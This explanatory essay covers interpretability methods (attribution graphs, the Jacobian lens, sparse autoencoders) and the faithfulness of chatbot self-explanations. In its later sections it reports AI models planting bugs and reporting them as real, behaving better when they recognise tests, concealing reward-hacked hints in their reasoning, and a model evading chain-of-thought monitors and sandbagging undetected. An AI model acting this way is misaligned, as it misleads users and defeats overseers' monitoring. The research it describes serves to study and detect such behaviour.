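Copying an activation into the run that lacks the behaviour tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce it, given everything else in that run, while disrupting the activation in the run that has the behaviour tests whether it is necessary. In the nine-number essay marker, copying either activation from the passing essay into the failing one restores half the difference in score, but the essay passes only with both, so neither is sufficient. Copying either *a* = 0 or *b* = 3 into the passing essay makes it fail by lowering its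 score from 7 to 1, so both of its original activations are necessary.

When a network has several routes to the same output, each may be sufficient on its own, so none is necessary. This may be why switching off any one of the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had almost no effect. Ameisen and colleagues often found several mechanisms contributing to one output in parallel, so they warn against treating necessity as the test of whether a mechanism is real.

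### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In the attribution graph for the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found groups of features that they labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Dallas" group activated the "Texas" group, and the "capital" group separately activated "say a capital". Both routes then raised the score of "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so they hypothesized that the model worked through Texas and used a direct association at the same time.

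The team finalized the labels and groups before running the tests. They then suppressed one group at a time in the original model by setting each feature in the group to a negative multiple of its normal value.

Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" directly made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The two routes are therefore at least partly separate, as predicted from the graph.

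The most informative test replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of another state. If the answer depends on this representation, the model should give the other state's capital. To find a replacement, Lindsey and colleagues traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified a group of "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

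Memorising the sentence alone would not explain that answer. The swap shows that the model used the Texas features, and that the California features were enough to redirect the answer in this context. Swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but some required a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into this circuit.

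Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Features don't normally take negative values, so the suppression experiments put the model into a state it would not reach by itself. The technique also holds the earlier layers at their altered values while the change takes effect, so any direct effects within those layers are bound to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output, such as the answer "Sacramento", as the most important evidence.

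The shortcut is less certain than the Texas step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model whose true computation was known. The transcoder sometimes replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations, even though the outputs still matched, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. An apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin could therefore be a longer computation that the transcoder has represented as a single step. Such an error would hide intermediate steps, so it is no reason to doubt that the model uses Texas.

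More general checks had mixed results. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes to the corrected replacement model and to the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions, but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

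Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the team calls them a biased sample. Even in those cases, the findings capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas result therefore establishes that a production model can answer a question in two internal steps, but we can't tell from a collection of successes how often it does so.

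Researchers elsewhere can't repeat the experiment on Claude, because its weights are not public, but they can use the method on other models. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The free program *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs for models that already have transcoders and lets users test features by changing them.

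### Reading words from the middle of a network

Finding one intermediate step in the Dallas case took a transcoder with millions of features and a lot of manual labelling. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a way to look for such steps that takes less effort, and tested it on many more questions. Their method, the Jacobian lens, translates the activations at a given layer into a ranked list of words.

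A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case, it records how much each number at the model's final layer would change if each number at an earlier layer changed slightly. These slopes differ from one prompt to the next, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged them over a thousand prompts:

*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final)/∂*h*(*ℓ*).

The average includes effects on both the current and later positions in the text. To read the activations *h*(*ℓ*), the lens multiplies them by *J*(*ℓ*) and then applies the model's own last step to get a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations generally make the model more likely to produce, now or later, though they need not appear in the actual answer.

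Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although that word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word in the lens corresponds to a direction in the activations. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" along their directions and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "6".

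They repeated this on 50 two-step factual questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The predicted new answer became the model's top-ranked answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are success rates on a defined set of questions, unlike the share of prompts in the Dallas work. But the questions were short and had known intermediate steps, so the figures don't show how well the method would work on a long piece of advice.

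The direction for "spider" might already contain some of "8", in which case the swap would just insert a new answer. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared where in the network each kind of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept worked earlier, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed the number of legs.

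They also tested whether the word directions have a special role. For 90 two-step questions, they built a representation of the intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the activations from different prompts that implied the concept, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split this representation into a combination of at most 25 word directions and a remainder.

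| Part swapped | Share of the representation's variance | Predicted answer came first |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions | Roughly 10–15% | 61% |
| Everything else | Roughly 85–90% | 28% |
| Everything else, with the concept's word directions held at their normal values | Roughly 85–90% | 6% |

Most of the effect on the answer came from the smaller part. Even the 28% seems to have come mainly from changes to the word directions in later layers, because it fell to 6% when the researchers blocked those changes.

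Finding a concept in the activations does not show that the model is using it for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in one language and swapped the direction for that language with the direction for another, such as Spanish with French. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in both tasks, so only the intervention revealed the difference.

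A broader experiment removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was already likely to produce next. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text were hardly affected. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model writing down intermediate results instead of carrying them in its activations.

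The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. The comparison is about function, and the researchers take no position on whether the model experiences anything. To test whether one representation serves many uses, they swapped concepts such as "France" and "China" in questions about capitals, languages, continents and other topics. Only 76 of 192 swaps produced the predicted answer, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

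In its basic form, the lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection", a type of attack on chatbots, appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and the researchers can't make sense of some of the lists. In roughly the first third of the network, the results are mostly noise. Anthropic ran the main experiments on its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* has reproduced a small example on an open model.

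### What an attribution cannot provide

An attribution for the Dallas prompt would divide the credit for "Austin" among its words. "Dallas" and "capital" would presumably get large shares, but they could get the same shares in a model that had memorised the sentence, because deleting either word would spoil the answer there too. "Texas" would get no credit in either model because it isn't in the input.

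Testing more cities would not show whether the model identifies the state before the capital, because it could have memorised many answers. The swap inside the model tests that intermediate step directly. If a model gave the wrong capital, its activations could also help a developer see whether it had identified the wrong state or had identified the right one and gone wrong afterwards.

Internal tests can also help explain why training changed a model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it on 27 records of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. The model had to write a progress report, and nobody asked it to reflect. Another language model graded the reports for dishonesty, from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the planted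 bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after.

The lens showed that words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more prominent in the activations before the model began its report. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection, the trained model's dishonesty score rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. An attribution could have shown which parts of the record influenced a report, but not that the improvement depended on these representations.

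The explanation was less complete in a second test, which used 100 role-plays where the model had hidden instructions to deceive the user. Training lowered the average deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 related word directions raised it only to 0.23. The same removal raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the rise in the trained model may have been unrelated to what the training had added.

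## What a mechanistic account leaves uncertain

When researchers swapped the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Concluding that their account is the true explanation of the original answer assumes that the features are real parts of the network, that no rival account would pass the same tests, that theirs includes everything that matters to the answer, and that people can understand it.

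### Whether features are real parts

Neurons are parts of a network by design, but it is less certain that features are. Researchers usually get features by training a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, which starts from random weights. If the features belong to the model under study, different random starts should produce mostly the same ones.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The autoencoders had about 32,000 features each and processed the same text in the same order, differing only in their starting weights. Each feature has one direction for detecting it in the model's activations and another for reconstructing those activations. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair features across the two autoencoders so that the pairs were as similar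 as possible. They counted a feature as shared if both directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, an average of about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

People could interpret many of the unmatched features. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in the second autoencoder responded to word fragments. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder would probably never have found the country-name feature.

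The amount of disagreement depends on the autoencoders' design and training. Autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, like the one described earlier, were more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active. Larger autoencoders agreed less, and longer training increased agreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that more data also helps. It compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. In one setup, 2% of features matched at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Yet even with the smallest sample, the reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that another training run would produce the same features.

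Ghosh and colleagues summarise two replies to this. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by the features stay similar, even between different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small regions of the activation space that recur across training runs. On this view, the autoencoders find the same region but represent it with different axes. That is reassuring for claims about the region, but the claim that "the Texas feature" caused an answer is about a particular axis.

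Researchers can check features against the truth only when they have made the data themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that autoencoders recovered 9% of the true features. One possible cause of such failures is that some features always occur together. Reconstruction alone can't separate them (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), and the sparsity penalty can even favour the wrong answer. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and always appear together, each with an activation of 1. Representing them separately gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activations with an activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the merged feature.

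Features can also have unexpected gaps. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that does not activate on "short", because a narrower feature for that word has absorbed this case and activates instead.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way, and that people shouldn't treat the result as a list of the features the model actually uses. The Sacramento result still holds, because activating the California features did change the answer, whatever another autoencoder might have found. But the swap shows only that this pattern of activations influences the answer, and the network may not treat the pattern as a unit.

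### How many explanations fit one network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to mechanistic accounts by looking for several explanations of a single model. This differs from the Rashomon effect, which concerns several models that fit the same data.

They used networks so small that a computer could search through the possible explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this. Here are two of them, with their intermediate steps:

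| Inputs A, B | A or B | Not both | Both steps true? | A without B | B without A | Either step true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the field's usual strategies. In the first, researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. The team ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates that fitted the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

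The same activations can fit two different descriptions of what a neuron computes. Suppose a neuron's activation is A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1. Someone who counts the neuron as "on" above 0.5 will say that it computes "A or B", while someone who uses a cut-off of 1.5 will say that it computes "A and B". Nothing in the neuron itself indicates where the cut-off should be.

In the second strategy, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and search for its steps in the activations. A match is perfect if changing a step in the algorithm and changing the corresponding activations in the network always have the same effect on the output. The team tested two candidate algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 perfect matches in total, including at least one for each algorithm.

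Slightly larger networks had far more explanations. Excluding networks for which the search found none, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The conflict is somewhat smaller than the huge numbers suggest. If a network has two routes to the same output, a circuit containing either route will reproduce that output when run alone, and the right conclusion is that the network has both. But claiming that a neuron computes "or" is different from claiming that it computes "and", and a fuller list of routes wouldn't reconcile the two claims.

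XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so few cases can rule out a wrong explanation. When the team trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model does a vast number of tasks with the same weights, so fewer explanations may fit its computations. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why, which seems fair.

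One response they discuss is to stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that lets people predict and control the network. Another is to make the tests stricter. Choosing the simplest circuit isn't enough, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different one. They see more promise in the theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to cover all of the network's states and to give a causal justification for leaving any component out. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass many tests of different kinds.

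It may be impossible to narrow the mechanistic explanations of a model down to one. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. A developer who wants to control a model can probably accept this, but it is a bigger problem for a pupil contesting a mark given by a program, because the school could choose whichever of two equally well-tested explanations made the program look better.

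### What the account leaves out

Percentages such as the 22% reconstruction error of the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder are hard to interpret. Another common measure is loss recovered, which compares a model running on reconstructed activations with the same model after researchers have disabled the layer:

loss recovered = (loss with reconstruction − loss when disabled) / (original loss − loss when disabled).

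The loss here is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Suppose it is 2 originally, 10 with the layer disabled and 2.4 with the reconstruction. The loss recovered is then 95%, which is high mainly because disabling the layer increases the loss so much. But the 0.4 increase that remains with the reconstruction means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token has fallen by about a third, since *e*^(−0.4) is about 0.67.

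Lindsey and colleagues got no satisfying insight from roughly three-quarters of the prompts they tried. The 50% agreement between the 18-layer model and its replacement is also little evidence of how well the two would agree on unusual inputs, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the test used short texts of the kind the transcoder was trained on.

In one stricter test, researchers write a description of each feature, simulate its activations from the description alone, and check whether the model still works when the simulated values replace the real ones. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, says that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests anyone can devise.

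How much an incomplete explanation matters depends on the claim. "A representation of Texas influenced the answer" can be true even if a fifth of the activations remain unexplained. "The pupil's name had no influence on the mark" needs much more evidence, because the influence could run through the unexplained part. This claim can at least be partly checked from outside by changing the name and running the program again. An incomplete list of a model's features also can't confirm that the model will never lie, as some researchers have hoped a complete list could.

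### Whether anyone can understand it

A graph that included everything might have thousands of nodes and millions of edges. Even if every edge correctly described an influence, someone who asked why the model output "Austin" would still have to work out which nodes and edges mattered. The published account of the Dallas prompt is easy to follow because it uses a pruned graph with features grouped by hand, and the interventions tested those groups.

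Barez and colleagues suggest measuring understanding by how much better people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs when they have the explanation. By that standard, a correct graph doesn't add to people's understanding if it doesn't improve their predictions. They also warn that an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to an expert in another field, and vice versa.

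Making features easier to describe doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Ghosh and colleagues trained some autoencoders on randomly chosen activations and others on activations chosen to be as varied as possible. Automatically written descriptions of the features scored higher with the varied activations in 79% of comparisons, but the autoencoders trained on random activations generally preserved the language model's predictions better.

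Some newer circuits are much simpler than earlier ones. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name to end a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the units that compute attention, with 64 channels each, and they left the MLP blocks unexplained. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports that OpenAI's weight-sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity, and that a person can often fully understand such a circuit in a day's work. However, OpenAI trained those models to be simple, and ordinary models may not contain circuits like these.

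A reply posted under the essay argues that full human understanding is impossible because a model absorbs more detail than any person could hold in mind. Looking up only the part relevant to one question doesn't solve this, since one would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns the answer. This is a strong objection to full understanding, but a much weaker one to the claim that people can understand a single step, such as the step through Texas.

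### Autoencoders in a practical task

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, setting aside the question of true features. The requests included some containing a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training. The researchers expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to depend less on quirks of its training examples, and so to work better on new kinds of request.

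The rival method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The team used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 prompts of different kinds for the harder test. The harder set had unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the harder set, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe fitted to the autoencoder's reconstruction also did significantly worse than one fitted to the real activations, so the reconstruction had evidently lost information about harmful intent.

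Smith and colleagues don't claim to know why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many concepts, or the model may have one that the autoencoder failed to learn. They did find the autoencoder's features useful for spotting formatting quirks in their data, and they removed those quirks before the comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such quirks too, and that adding autoencoders to a set of standard detection methods didn't consistently improve results. It leaves open whether autoencoders help with other tasks.

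These results don't make a linear probe a better explanation, because a probe can show that information is present in the activations, but later layers may never use it. A probe also needs labelled examples, so people have to know what they are looking for. Still, the DeepMind team found the results disappointing enough to make autoencoder research a lower priority.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

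Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends more generally that researchers pick a measurable task that stands in for an important safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and judge their work by whether it succeeds at the task.

In Anthropic's existing tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a single pair of prompts to get a direction for "this is a test", then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did not beat this much simpler method, and the researchers still had only a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals.

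The pragmatic case also rests on doubts about the alternative. Google DeepMind sees no sign that the autoencoders' errors are going away. Networks often compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Most circuits explain one-word answers, while current systems work through long texts and external tools. In an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the team, Wiblin summed up the more modest hope as detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other safety methods covering what is missed.

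*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should still aim to understand networks completely. It compares the pragmatic style to fixing software by toggling settings until it works. The fix may stop working at any time, and nobody will know why. It can also be hard to tell from a model's behaviour which of two hypotheses about it is true, such as whether or not it is hiding its aims. Complete understanding would help there, and some of it might carry over to future models that look very different. The essay accepts that the goal may be impossible but argues that the potential benefit justifies trying.

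According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue repeated sequences, led to improvements in a different type of language model. This practical benefit supports studying mechanisms, but it isn't evidence that complete understanding is achievable.

The two camps mostly disagree about how researchers should spend their time, and Google DeepMind says explicitly that ambitious work shouldn't stop. Neither camp offers much yet to someone who wants an explanation of a particular decision. Subtracting a direction from a model's activations can show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, but it doesn't explain any single answer, and no complete mechanistic account exists yet.

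### What a well-supported claim looks like

Barez and colleagues propose judging mechanistic claims on five dimensions. Applied to the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out "Austin" by way of Texas, they look like this:

| Dimension | Question | The Texas claim |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores match the effects of changing the components? | Suppressing each group had roughly the effects that the graph predicted |
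| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | The graph contains error nodes and doesn't explain the attention patterns |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new random seeds, settings and wordings? | A full test would need retrained transcoders and reworded prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Swapping in California changed the answer to "Sacramento" |
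| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or repair the model? | This would need a study with people |

Causal validity has three measures. Necessity is the share of performance lost when researchers disable the components being tested, and sufficiency is the share that remains when they disable everything else. In the nine-number essay marker, the passing essay scored 7. Setting neuron A to 0 lowers the score to 1, so A's necessity is 6/7, or 0.86. Neuron B was already 0, so disabling it changes nothing and A's sufficiency is 1. Specificity is the share of a component's total effect that falls on the behaviour being studied. If disabling a component lowers accuracy by 30 points on state capitals and by 5 on each of two unrelated tasks, its specificity is 30/40, or 0.75. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing necessity and sufficiency with the results for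 random components, since disabling almost any component may reduce performance.

They acknowledge that the pass marks for these measures may lack a theoretical basis, and that testing all five dimensions could require too many resources for large studies. High scores also wouldn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one that fits, because the rival algorithms in the XOR network both got perfect scores on a demanding causal test.

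A narrower, well-supported version of the claim that "the model thinks of Texas first" would be that, on a stated set of questions about state capitals, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a representation of the state that influences its answer. The evidence reported with it would include the share of trials in which replacing that representation produced the other state's capital, the same share for random replacements, and the result with retrained features. It would also need the caveats that the model may have other routes from Dallas to Austin and that nobody has yet explained how its attention moved the information between words.

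## Explanations that a chatbot gives of itself

A pupil whose essay has failed can ask the chatbot that marked it, "Why did you say that?" She will get a fluent answer without needing an attribution method or access to the model's weights. Such an answer is a self-explanation, meaning the reasons that a language model states for its own output. Self-explanations come in three kinds:

- A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the chain can influence the answer.
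- A justification gives reasons after the answer. It comes too late to have influenced the answer, though the reasons may still be the right ones.
- A report on internal states describes what went on inside the network, as in "I thought of Texas first".

The chatbot answers the pupil's question with a justification, a report or a mixture of the two. To write this reply, the network runs again on the whole conversation. It could in principle use activations from its earlier answer through attention. But it could also explain the mark as it would explain one given by anybody else, by writing what people usually write about such essays.

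### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. In the attribution graph, which maps the influence of features on one another, two paths run side by side:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92.
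- The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and this feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.

The two results together favour 95, because it is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that contains no sums, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude can predict the year by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which confirms that the feature affects the last digit.

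The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), which is the method taught in schools. The graph for the 95 in this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum on its own, so the model had not switched to the school method in the chat.

The reply is partly right, since the school method and the network's method both use 6 + 9 and both give 95. To get the 9 in the tens place, the school method adds the tens exactly and includes a carried 1, while the network estimates the whole sum. Someone who believed the reply might expect Claude's mistakes to come from forgotten carries, but a poor estimate would be a more likely cause.

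Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and to add because training adjusted its weights towards correct answers. Nothing required the explanation to match the procedure. The reply needn't be a lie, as there is no sign that Claude could have described the real procedure and chose not to. The example shows that a model can do something well and still describe its method incorrectly, though it covers only one sum in one small model, and attribution graphs leave out part of the computation.

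### Working backwards from an answer

A chain of thought can also misdescribe how the model reached its answer, even though the model writes it before answering. Lindsey and colleagues compared three chains from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows that it did compute the square root of 64. The other two required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one, and the graph suggests that it guessed.

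In the last case, the problem involved multiplying a cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and gotten 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. Inside the network, however, it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to that answer.

When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's working also changed and ended at the new answer. In the square-root problem, the suggestions caused some second-guessing, but the model always reached the right answer. This test requires no access to the network's activations, so researchers can repeat it on many models.

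### The planted-hint experiment

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on a new question, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models never mentioned the pattern in their chains of thought.

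Later experiments mostly plant the hint in words. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the following procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of hint-induced answer changes in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 25% in Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, scored 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so more detail did not make an explanation more trustworthy. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned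 this less than 2% of the time.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. Barez and colleagues cite another study in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, and Young found a rate of 74.8% for the same model. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and that the model may have changed since Anthropic tested it.

Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, and hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relationship to the size of the model. The type of hint also mattered:

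| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to mention ordinary social pressure in their reasoning, which is probably the influence pupils exert most often, for instance by telling a chatbot what they already think. But the figures for particular hints are uncertain. A second method, which first searched for keywords, put the rate for the professor hint at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A model can mention the professor without admitting that its answer depended on him, and the two methods evidently used different standards for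 what counts as an admission.

People who read only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that the models systematically suppress the information, but answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway, which could explain the gap without deliberate suppression.

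Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studied models on standard questions and looked for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and finding a different argument for it each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

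### Measurements on models from 2026

A chatbot can also pick up hints about its user from saved notes, emails or search results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2. In one scenario, the model advises on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees and receives evidence that the user is liberal or conservative. The evidence is either a plain summary or raw material, such as a browsing history, and appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

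Gema and colleagues took the answers that matched the user's preference and counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. Mentioning the preference alone didn't count. Such statements were less common in all 15 models when the evidence came from a tool than when the same wording came from a user message, and less common when the models had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Across all cases, every model also matched the preference without such a statement more often with tools than with user messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference by at most 7 points.

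Some of the answers that didn't mention being tailored to the user's preference may not have been tailored. Each question had two sides, and only 43% to 58% of answers matched the user's preference, depending on the condition, so many could have matched by chance. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the same model had taken no firm position without the evidence, but some coincidences probably remain.

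Outsiders depend largely on what developers publish about the most capable commercial models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone reading a chain of thought can detect misbehaviour. It differs from faithfulness because a chain can omit many influences and still reveal a plan to cheat. The overview gives no figures, but the model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

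OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. They found no evidence that it hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Since researchers told the model to evade its monitors in most of these tests, the results don't measure how often its reasoning misleads an ordinary user. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But the decline in what its chain of thought reveals is a reason not to assume that newer models will explain themselves better. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

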